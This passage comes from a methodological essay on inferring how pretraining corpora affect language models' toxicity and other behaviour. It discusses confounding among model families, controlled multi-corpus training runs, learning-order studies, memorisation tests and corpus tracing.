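Accuracy fell as the share of web pages rose, as the regression had predicted. The margin loss did not fit the prediction, because it was lowest at 50 per cent. Liu and colleagues conclude that the runs largely validate their predictions, but the accuracy results are weak evidence for or against them. The highest and lowest accuracy scores differ by about seven questions, or 0.8 points, with a standard error of about 2.2 points. Each mix also had only one run, so seed noise could have produced the differences in both measures.

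Raising the web share from 30 to 90 per cent also cuts everything else from 70 to 10 per cent, so even a large fall in truthfulness could come from losing encyclopaedias and books rather than from anything harmful in the web pages.

### Why 92 models are fewer than they seem

Seventeen of the 92 models are Pythia models. They differ in size, but all were trained with the same code and settings, on either the Pile or its deduplicated copy. They also share an unusual design in which the attention and feed-forward layers run in parallel. For LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the regression selected this design as a useful feature. The design could be useful because of its own effect on performance, or because it identifies a group of models trained on the Pile. Adding more Pythia sizes would not help separate these explanations.

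Survey statisticians have a similar problem when they interview several members of each household. If n models come in families of m, and a fraction ρ of the variation left after allowing for size is common to the whole family, the information about a feature that is constant within families is equivalent to that from about

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent models. With families of six and ρ equal to one half, 92 models are worth about 26. If everything left over is common to the family, they are worth about 15. These values of m and ρ are only illustrations, but a corpus is usually constant or nearly constant within a family, so the evidence about data always depends more on the number of families than on the number of models.

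In the check on web-like output, for example, the published significance level corresponds to about 28 models, but those models were trained on only three corpora (the Pile, RefinedWeb and the SmolLM corpus). The high correlation therefore shows that the method works on these three, but it is much weaker evidence of how the method would work on Meta's corpora.

Relatedness can also make cross-validation overstate how well the regression predicts. If the data used for fitting include the deduplicated version of Pythia 6.9B, for example, the regression can predict the original model's score well from features the family shares, even if it captures no general relationship between corpora and scores. An analyst can prevent this by keeping each family in a single fold, so that the regression is always tested on families left out of the fitting data.

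A related problem is that several features change together over time, because developers in any given year tend to adopt the same architecture, train for similar lengths and choose similar data. Liu and colleagues list these time effects among their limitations. Including the release date in the regression would help only if some models from each period had differed from the norm.

The selection of models for release can hide a real data effect. If developers publish only models that score above a certain level, a model trained on a poor corpus will be published only if something else about it, such as its architecture, is unusually good. Among the published models, poor data would then go with good architecture and would look less harmful than it is. Liu and colleagues checked for one form of publication bias, the tendency for imprecise results to look large. After correcting for it, they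 found only modest effects of architecture. For example, models with grouped-query attention scored 3.4 points higher on average. They acknowledge that no such correction can recover models that developers never trained or never released.

The method reproduced one result from controlled experiments, that a moderate amount of code in the corpus helps reasoning in ordinary language. It is useful for choosing which features to test in controlled experiments, and Liu and colleagues recommend it for that purpose. They do not claim to identify causes. They also say they did not focus on safety or social bias, and TruthfulQA is the only one of their 12 benchmarks commonly used as a safety test. Someone could add toxicity scores for all 92 models without training anything, but any association between those scores and web text would be open to the same objections.

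### Many corpora under one recipe

New training runs avoid these objections because the researchers decide which corpus goes with which recipe. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 25 corpora at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights, with three seeds for each combination. This produced 1,050 models and took about 820,000 GPU hours. At each size, the architecture and training settings were the same for all the corpora. Each model received about 100 tokens per weight, so the largest were trained on 100 billion tokens. Only the 1B models have three complete runs, because *DataDecide* stopped the second and third runs early at the smaller sizes.

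The corpora include C4, Dolma 1.7 and DCLM-Baseline (the main corpus of the DCLM project). Others are variations on these, such as Dolma without its Reddit posts, Dolma without its FLAN instruction examples, and three mixtures of Dolma and DCLM-Baseline.

Magnusson and colleagues tested whether a developer can choose a corpus by training small models. For each of the 300 pairs of corpora, they checked whether the corpus that did better with a small model also did better with the 1B models, averaged over three seeds. The proportion of pairs for which it did is the decision accuracy, and guessing would give 50 per cent. With models of 150 million weights, decision accuracy was about 80 per cent on the average of ten question-answering tests. This is useful to a developer because these models take about a fiftieth of the compute of the 1B models, but the small models' results favoured the wrong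 corpus in about 60 of the 300 pairs.

Prediction accuracy varied widely between tests. On ARC-Easy, which consists of simpler science questions, even tiny models were enough to rank the corpora fairly well. HellaSwag, which involves choosing the most plausible continuation of a description, required much larger ones. On BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions, predictions were hardly better than guessing unless they came from partly trained 1B models. Results on Social IQa, which covers everyday social situations, were hard to predict at every model size.

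Small models can misrank two corpora for two reasons. First, one corpus may be better for small models and the other for large ones. Magnusson and colleagues saw many such crossovers but found them hard to distinguish from noise. Second, the difference between the corpora may be smaller than the variation between runs. At 1B, the standard deviation between seeds reached 2 points for some corpora on most tests, which is higher than Madaan and colleagues measured on large tests. Chance could explain the contradiction between Llama's 7B and 13B toxicity scores only if the standard deviation were at least 1.2 points, so the higher figure makes that explanation more plausible. The tests and model sizes are different, however, so chance remains only a possible explanation.

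Extrapolating from several small model sizes did not beat ranking the corpora at one size, but using a finer measure often improved the predictions. When Magnusson and colleagues used the probability that a small model gave to the correct answer, instead of counting correct answers, decision accuracy rose from near chance to about 80 per cent on two programming tests but stayed near chance on two mathematics tests.

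Corpus rankings were more stable in *OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01* (Nezhurina, Franke and colleagues, 2025), which compares eight corpora at four model sizes from 130 million to 1.7 billion weights. The best corpora kept their ranks as model size increased. A likely reason is that these eight corpora come from different projects, whereas many of the 25 in *DataDecide* are variations on one another, so their scores are closer together and their order changes more easily.

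Even under one recipe, an average score can make one corpus's advantage over another look broader than it is. After a trillion tokens, the 1.7B model trained on Nemotron-CC-HQ averaged 66 per cent over 11 tests, and the one trained on DCLM-Baseline averaged 57 per cent. About three-quarters of that gap comes from two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, on which the DCLM model scored around chance. Nemotron-CC-HQ contains synthetic text written like instructions, and Nezhurina and colleagues attribute the MMLU result to practice with the format, so the gap is a real effect of the data but should not all be described as better knowledge.

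*Paloma* (2023) provides six more models, each with 1B parameters and trained on about 150 billion tokens of a different corpus: the Pile, Dolma, RedPajama, C4, an English portion of the multilingual corpus mC4, and Falcon RefinedWeb. They share a tokenizer, and the training procedure also controls the order of the data. *Paloma* is mainly a benchmark of how well models predict text from 546 domains, such as individual Reddit forums and programming languages, and its published results give only perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. *Paloma* cautions that perplexity on fringe forums is weak evidence about toxicity. A model that predicts abusive posts well has learned what they look like, which might help it recognise abuse, and it will not necessarily produce abuse when continuing an ordinary sentence.

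### Supplying the missing models

These collections contain the corpora needed for several of the comparisons between releases, or close substitutes for them.

| Comparison | Older corpus | Newer corpus | Models to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia and OLMo | The Pile | Dolma | *Paloma*, 1B |
| OLMo and OLMo 2 | Dolma 1.6 with additions, or Dolma 1.7 | DCLM-Baseline | Magnusson and colleagues, up to 1B |
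| Pythia and OLMo 2 | The Pile | DCLM-Baseline | Nezhurina and colleagues, up to 1.7B |

DCLM-Baseline is a substitute for OLMo 2's pretraining mix because Ai2 took most of the mix's web text from DCLM. But DCLM-Baseline lacks the mix's other sources. None of the models in the table went through OLMo 2's midtraining, so a researcher should compare them with OLMo 2 as it was before midtraining.

To estimate the data effect for OLMo and OLMo 2, she could run ToxiGen on the 1B models from *DataDecide*, since the test only requires a model to continue a sentence. She could use the cleaned prompts from Hosseini and colleagues and sample several continuations of each. She could then record both the number of toxic continuations and the average probability of toxicity the classifier assigns, because finer measures helped elsewhere. She should also test how well the models recognise toxicity, because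 Longpre and colleagues found that filtering can make a model worse at this while reducing its toxic output.

With R for the common recipe and a bar for the average over three seeds, her estimate is

Δ = Ȳ(DCLM-Baseline, R) − Ȳ(Dolma, R).

She could then subtract Δ from the difference between the released 1B models of OLMo and OLMo 2. The remainder would be an estimate of the effect of everything else that changed.

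If single runs vary by a standard deviation of s, Δ has a standard error of s√(2/3), or about 0.8s. Three runs on one corpus are too few to estimate s well, but she can combine the variation within each of the 25 corpora, which would also give her a measure of seed noise on ToxiGen. A difference would have to exceed about 1.6s to be significant at the 5 per cent level. If s is 1 point on ToxiGen, she could detect an effect of 2 points. If s is 2 points, she would need an effect of more than 3 points, which is larger than any of the differences between Llama 1 and Llama 2.

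The other corpora in *DataDecide* would help to interpret the result. If DCLM-Baseline lowers toxicity, models trained on mixtures with 25, 50 and 75 per cent of it should generally be less toxic than models trained only on the other corpus and more toxic than models trained only on DCLM-Baseline. Comparing Dolma with and without Reddit would test one suspected reason for OLMo's higher toxicity, although removing Reddit also increases the share of every other source.

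She would have to assume that the effect is about the same under the releases' own recipes as under R. She can partly check this because the three collections share some corpora. C4 and DCLM-Baseline appear in both *DataDecide* and *OPEN-SCI-REF*, and C4 and the Pile in both *Paloma* and *OPEN-SCI-REF*. If switching from C4 to the Pile changed toxicity by very different amounts in *Paloma* and *OPEN-SCI-REF*, the data effect would depend on the recipe, or on the number of tokens, which also differs. She can also measure the effect of a recipe for Pythia. The 1.3B model that Nezhurina and colleagues trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile has nearly the same corpus, token count and tokenizer as Pythia 1.4B, so most of any difference in toxicity would come from the rest of the recipe or from chance.

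The effect must also carry over to larger models. OLMo 2 7B took about 240 times as much compute as a 1B model from *DataDecide*. Even when the larger models took only about fifty times as much compute, rankings from the small models were wrong for one pair of corpora in five, and those tests measured knowledge and reasoning, not safety. A more efficient architecture widens the gap, since a design like Olmo Hybrid's learns as much from half the tokens. The researcher cannot test the step to 7B with these models, but she can test a shorter one by calculating decision accuracy for toxicity between 150 million and 1 billion weights. If the ranking of corpora by toxicity already changes over that range, she has little reason to trust it at 7 billion.

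A model that removes the gap in size may exist for the comparison of Pythia and Llama 1. Together AI's *RedPajama training progress* describes training a model with the architecture and tokenizer of Pythia's 7B model on RedPajama, the reconstruction of Llama 1's corpus. If the training settings and token count also match, this is the missing model with new data and the old recipe. With the run 40 per cent complete, Together AI, the model's developer, reported better results than with the Pile on a broad set of benchmarks, but gave no toxicity result.

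Magnusson and colleagues and Nezhurina and colleagues compared the corpora in the table only on capability tests. A brief search found no study that had run a safety test on the *DataDecide* models, though it could have missed one. Magnusson and colleagues point out that anyone can add a new test without further pretraining.

The closest published result is a comparison of released models in *DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced DCLM-Baseline. The paper reports that a model trained on this corpus produced toxic text about as often as Llama and Mistral base models and showed similar social biases, but identified toxic comments less accurately. It concludes that the corpus contains about as much bias and toxicity as the other models' corpora, but similar scores do not establish this because the models' recipes also differed. Based on Longpre and colleagues' experiments, one would expect a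 corpus with less toxic text to produce a model that is worse at recognizing toxic comments, but differences in size, training length or architecture could also explain the result. Running the same test on the *DataDecide* models trained on Dolma and DCLM-Baseline would remove those differences.

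## Findings that hold although everything changed at once

Testing the *DataDecide* models for toxicity would provide an estimate of how pretraining data affects toxicity. Some conclusions about successive releases don't need that estimate, because they hold whichever change caused the difference between releases.

### Patterns that recur in every generation

If the same behaviour appears in Pythia, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, it does not require any one of their corpora, because the corpora differ. Nor does it require anything else that at least one of the models lacks. Changing many things at once helps here, because each difference between the models rules out another possible requirement. Features common to all three, such as next-token prediction or a large share of English web pages in the training data, could still be necessary.

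Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, looked for such a pattern in how predictions change during pretraining. They took about 78,000 words in ordinary sentences and recorded the probability p that a model gave to each word. At each checkpoint, they fitted the equation

log p = β₀ + β₁ log f + β₂ log g + β₃ s,

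where f is the word's overall frequency, g estimates how likely the word is after the four words before it, based on counts in a corpus, and s is its similarity in meaning to the rest of the context. Early in training, β₁ rises steeply, so the model mostly favours common words. Then β₁ falls while β₂ rises, as the model learns common phrases. Finally, the coefficients level off. The equation explains 86 to 98 per cent of the variation in predictions when the influence of frequency is at its peak, and still at least half at the end of training.

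The analysis covers 1,418 model instances, but many are checkpoints from the same training runs, so they amount to far fewer independent tests. The Pythia models and a set of GPT-2 models trained on OpenWebText go through the same phases, although they differ in corpus, tokenizer and developer. Michaelov and colleagues also trained 18 small models, with six seeds each for a transformer like Pythia's and two recurrent architectures, Mamba and RWKV. For each seed, the three architectures received the same text in the same order through the same tokenizer, which makes this a controlled test of architecture. From the 80th training step onwards, the models' predictions correlated at 0.93 or higher, even between architectures. However, this test covers only about 2 billion tokens of training and models of 130 to 169 million weights.

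The phases come in the same order in every model studied, but at different times. Larger Pythia models generally reach each phase sooner than smaller ones, whereas the larger of the two GPT-2 sizes reaches them later. Michaelov and colleagues left out sentences that a classifier gave more than a 10 per cent chance of being toxic, so it is unclear whether predictions of abusive language go through the same phases.

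Different models also acquire skills in a similar order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested checkpoints from Pythia, OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and two models from the LLM360 project on 91 simple tasks. Some tasks combine others, such as turning "run" into "running" and then putting it in capitals. They counted a skill as acquired at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold. Copying came first in every model, and multi-step arithmetic came late. Across 45 pairs of models, the Spearman correlation between the orders averaged 0.81 with a threshold of 80 per cent.

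| Models compared | Main differences | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B and Olmo 3 7B | Corpus, context length, attention | 0.93 |
| OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1.4B | Almost everything except size | 0.92 |
| Amber 7B and Crystal 7B (LLM360) | Corpus: mainly prose or much more code | 0.87 |
| OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 2 13B | Size | 0.72 |
| OLMo 2 13B and Pythia 410M | Almost everything, including size | 0.64 |

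The order in which the 1B OLMo 2 model learns skills is closer to that of a similarly sized Pythia model than to that of the 13B OLMo 2 model. Size therefore seems to affect the order of these skills more than the corpus does.

The average of 0.81 probably overstates how closely the models agree on the order of learning, because Liu, Sun and colleagues give all the tasks that a model never masters the same place at the end of its list. If two models failed the same quarter of the tasks and learned the others in unrelated orders, their correlation would still be about 0.57. If they failed the same half, it would be about 0.86. Failing the same tasks is also a regularity, but it doesn't show that models learn tasks in the same order.

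When Liu, Sun and colleagues instead dated each skill to the point where a model reached a fixed fraction of its own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5, and for some pairs of models it was close to zero. They attribute the fall to weak models that reach half of a very low best score early in training. Fewer ties at the end of the list could also have contributed. The correlation between OLMo 2 7B and Olmo 3 7B stayed above 0.7, so the similarity between these two generations is better supported than the similarity across all the families.

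Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, compared Pythia and Olmo 3 using about thirty hand-written pairs such as "I love books" and "I love book". By the end of training, both generations gave the correct form a probability 30 to 35 times as high as the incorrect one. This similarity is a sound finding, though the test was small. Both the larger and smaller Pythia models they examined had begun to improve by about 100 million tokens. It is unknown when Olmo 3 began to improve, because its first checkpoint after the start of training comes at about 4 billion tokens.

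Shirin Abkenar and colleagues also conclude that models learn grammatical forms before meanings, but their evidence is weaker. They count a word's meaning as learned when its internal representation comes to resemble the one in the final checkpoint. This resemblance levels off after about 100 billion of Pythia's 300 billion tokens and 2 trillion of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion, about a third of the way through each run. The measure may therefore reflect the length of the training run rather than when the model learned what words mean.

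Shirin Abkenar and colleagues also compare two separately released models. Olmo 3 became better than Pythia at picking out unrelated words from a list, which they attribute to its roughly 19 times as many training tokens. But the models also differ in corpus, tokenizer and architecture, and the improvement comes from one example list. Across 16 lists, both models gave the most unrelated sets of words only about the share of probability expected by chance.

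### Why stability does not mean the data has no effect

If a toxicity score stays the same from one release to the next, the effects of the new data and the new training recipe may have cancelled out. That is unlikely to happen at every release unless the developer adjusts one to offset the other.

Developers adjust assistants through safety training, and a developer who continues this training until an assistant meets a fixed target will release similarly safe assistants whatever the pretraining corpora contain. A stable refusal rate across several generations is therefore weak evidence that pretraining data has no effect on refusals. Stability in base models is less likely to come from this kind of adjustment, although midtraining can include instruction data.

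Corpora can also be too similar to reveal an effect. According to *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024), the first OLMo, Llama 1 and the RedPajama models were all trained on C4 and other text from Common Crawl, and the Pile also contains Common Crawl pages. A pattern shared by models trained on these corpora might disappear in one trained only on novels or court records.

Michaelov and colleagues repeated their analysis with word and phrase counts from the wrong corpus, using the Pile for models trained on OpenWebText and the reverse. The results hardly changed, which illustrates how similar the two corpora are for this purpose. The phases do not depend on which of the two a model learned from, but a large effect would have been surprising given such similar phrase statistics. To show that data makes no important difference to a behaviour, a researcher would need controlled runs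 on corpora that differ in the relevant respect, and enough of them to rule out any effect large enough to matter.

### Counterexamples to general rules

A single release can refute a claim about all releases. Llama 2 7B was trained on twice as many tokens as Llama 1 7B and had a lower ToxiGen score. Unless the drop was due to chance, this is a counterexample to the claim that a model trained on more text is always more toxic than its predecessor. It is a counterexample whichever change lowered the score, because the claim covers every release trained on more text.

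The weaker claim that more text raises toxicity *if nothing else changes* could still be true, since another change may have lowered Llama 2 7B's score. Release comparisons can therefore refute claims that data has a certain effect whatever else changes, but most careful claims about data effects allow for other changes.

Counterexamples are more useful against claims that something is necessary. For example, the Llama 1 base model's refusals in *Base LLMs refuse too* refute the claim that a base model can refuse only if it was trained on ChatGPT's answers. This holds regardless of differences in tokenizer or architecture between models. Chatbot text could still make refusals more frequent, but that is a separate question about the effect of data.

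Liu, Sun and colleagues studied the order in which models learn skills, and hypothesized that a model never learns a combined task before the simpler tasks it consists of. The order was as predicted in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 the combined task emerged before one of its parts, and in 3 before both. Strictly, these 22 cases refute the rule, though the predicted order was still more common. But the three clearest exceptions all involve the task of giving a first letter, so a fault in that test might explain them.

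A counterexample also has to be larger than the noise, and searching through many releases makes it easy to find a false one. Suppose extra text always raises toxicity by 1 point, but each model has seed noise of 1 point and the choice of prompts adds an error of 0.7 points. The measured difference would then have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, and about a quarter of comparisons would show a fall. Four independent comparisons would have about a 70 per cent chance of producing at least one apparent counterexample. The fall at 7B could therefore be due to chance, so it weakens the claim about toxicity but doesn't refute it.

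### Text and facts that must come from the data

If a model writes out a long, distinctive passage that it was not given, such as a page of a novel, that passage was almost certainly in its training data. A larger size or a different tokenizer may help the model memorize the passage, but neither can supply the words.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, turned this into a measurement. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50:

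p = ∏ Pr(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁), for t = 51 to 100,

where zₜ is the token at position t. They then moved about 10 characters further into the book and repeated the calculation. They counted a passage as memorised if p was at least 0.1 per cent. This is a demanding requirement, since a model that gives each token a 90 per cent chance reaches only 0.5 per cent.

To check for false positives, Llama models were tested on four books published after the models were trained. In one of these books, no passage came close to the threshold, apart from familiar material such as the copyright notice. The table shows what share of two other books lies in passages with a p of at least 1 per cent.

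| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* (%) | *Sandman Slim* (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89 | 0.38 |

According to Cooper and colleagues, all three models were trained on Books3, which contains both novels, but their recall of the first ranges from almost nothing to nearly the whole book. Model size, the length of training and copies elsewhere in the corpus could all contribute to the difference. So although extensive recall is strong evidence that a text was in the data, a lack of recall is hardly any evidence that it was left out. If OLMo failed to recite a novel from Books3, that would not confirm that Ai2 had removed the collection.

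A model's ability to recall a text also does not show which file the text came from. Microsoft's Phi 4, which did not train on whole copyrighted books, could complete a few passages of one of the books in the study. These passages were quotations from the Bible and from a speech by Barack Obama, which many other sources reproduce.

A model can complete predictable text correctly by following the pattern, even if the exact sequence was absent from its training data, so a correct completion can falsely suggest that the model was trained on that text. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives examples such as a list of consecutive dates and the alphabet with hyphens between the letters. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a controlled way to study this. It identified sequences that an OLMo 2 1B checkpoint had memorised, removed every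 exact copy of 1,000 of them from the data, and trained again to see how many the new model could still complete.

Facts can also serve as traces. If a model knows the result of an election that could have gone either way, its training data probably included text written after the election. The drugs that Li, Tang and colleagues invented are an even clearer case, because facts about them existed only in the researchers' own corpus. But a correct answer about these drugs shows only that the data contained enough information to work it out, not that any document stated it, since the models could infer some of the facts that the researchers had removed.

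Cheng and colleagues used a similar idea to estimate the age of training text. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 frequently edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023 and measured how well each model predicted them. Pythia models of every size they tested did best on versions from around March 2020, the date of the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. The method doesn't require access to the corpus, so researchers could use it to estimate the age of the training text for recent Llama models, whose crawl dates Meta has not disclosed.

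However, the estimate indicates which versions of a text are most common in a corpus, not how recent its newest text is. RedPajama includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet models trained on it predict the 2019 versions best. Cheng and colleagues found that recent web crawls contain many old copies of pages, and that deduplication misses copies with small changes. A corpus can also contain text from a site it excludes. RefinedWeb left out Wikipedia's own site, but a model trained only on RefinedWeb still did best on Wikipedia text from around January 2020, because other websites had copied it.

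Questions about events have the same limitation. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tested OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and estimated that its reliable knowledge ends in September 2023, whereas OpenAI gives a cutoff of July 2024. When asked for its cutoff, the model gave September 2021. A researcher who relied on that answer would conclude that the model could not have been trained on any ChatGPT output.

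### What an open corpus makes it possible to check

When the corpus is public, a researcher can find out how often a text occurs in it, in which documents, and at which stage of training, rather than inferring from a trace that the text was in the data.

Ai2's OLMoTrace does this automatically (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). It takes a model's answer and finds the longest stretches that appear word for word in the training data. Searching trillions of tokens from beginning to end would take too long, so the system uses an index that lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. With this index, it can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. OLMoTrace keeps the matches that are long or contain rare words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how closely they resemble the whole conversation. This takes about 4.5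 seconds for an answer of typical length.

OLMoTrace's index for the 32B OLMo 2 assistant covers about 4.6 trillion tokens from pretraining, 34 billion from midtraining and 1.6 billion from post-training. The most useful result is often the training stage in which a match appears. When one OLMo model correctly solved a math competition problem, OLMoTrace found a line of the calculation in the post-training data. Someone comparing that model's math score with an older model's would have reason to examine post-training before attributing an improvement to better web pages.

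Even an exact match does not show why the model wrote the sentence. The model might have written the same words without that document, by combining others. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to interpret the retrieved documents as having a causal effect on the answer. To test for such an effect, a researcher would have to remove the documents and retrain the model.

Conversely, a source can be important without matching word for word. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts the match, and on passages of more than 15 tokens OLMoTrace did much worse than another method at ranking the true source near the top. So a search that finds no match can rule out an exact copy, but not a paraphrase or a translation.

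### Why a safety disposition seldom leaves a trace

A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, or to continue hostile prompts with abuse, is how often it does so across many situations. Thousands of documents may each contribute a little to that tendency, but no single document contains it. The architecture, post-training and the amount of training can also change it without adding any new text.

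The wording of a refusal is weak evidence of its origin. Sentences like "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" occur in customer-service pages, novels, chatbot answers and post-training data. OLMoTrace is poorly suited to such sentences because it favours long and unusual phrases. It keeps only one phrase per 20 tokens of an answer, so a short refusal would usually have a single highlighted phrase, perhaps one that repeats the topic of the request. If a model produces an insult that also appears in a forum post, the post may have supplied the words, but that does not explain why this model insults people more often than its predecessor.

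Traces are more useful when the harm lies in the content itself. If a model recites a private person's telephone number, a search of the corpus can show whether the masking of personal information failed. If it gives a distinctive set of instructions for making a weapon, a search can show whether those instructions were in the corpus. Even then, if two releases reveal such material at different rates, the difference could be due to model size or refusal training, as the results for *Harry Potter* suggest.

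### The evidence that each kind of claim needs

| Claim | Evidence needed | What could make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| The newer release is less toxic on a given test | Scores for both models under the same settings | Too few prompts; results that change with the settings |
| A behaviour does not require a particular corpus or design | The same behaviour in a model without that corpus or design | Hidden overlap between the corpora |
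| Changing the data makes no important difference | Controlled runs on clearly different corpora, with enough seeds to rule out an important effect | Corpora that are alike in the relevant respect |
| A rule about all releases is false | One release that breaks it by more than the noise | Picking the exception from many comparisons |
| A text was in the training data | Exact recall of a long, unpredictable passage, with checks on text the model cannot have read | Copies in other sources; patterns that are easy to continue |
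| A text was not in the training data | A search of the full corpus for every stage of training | Paraphrases, translations and altered copies |
| New data changed a model's safety | Controlled runs that differ only in their data, repeated with several seeds | Seed noise; a different effect under another recipe |
| One filter or source caused the change | Controlled runs that differ only in that filter or source | Side effects, such as less text or more repetition |
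| Data explains a stated part of the difference between two releases | Models that combine each release's data with the other's recipe | Interaction between data and recipe; estimates from much smaller models |
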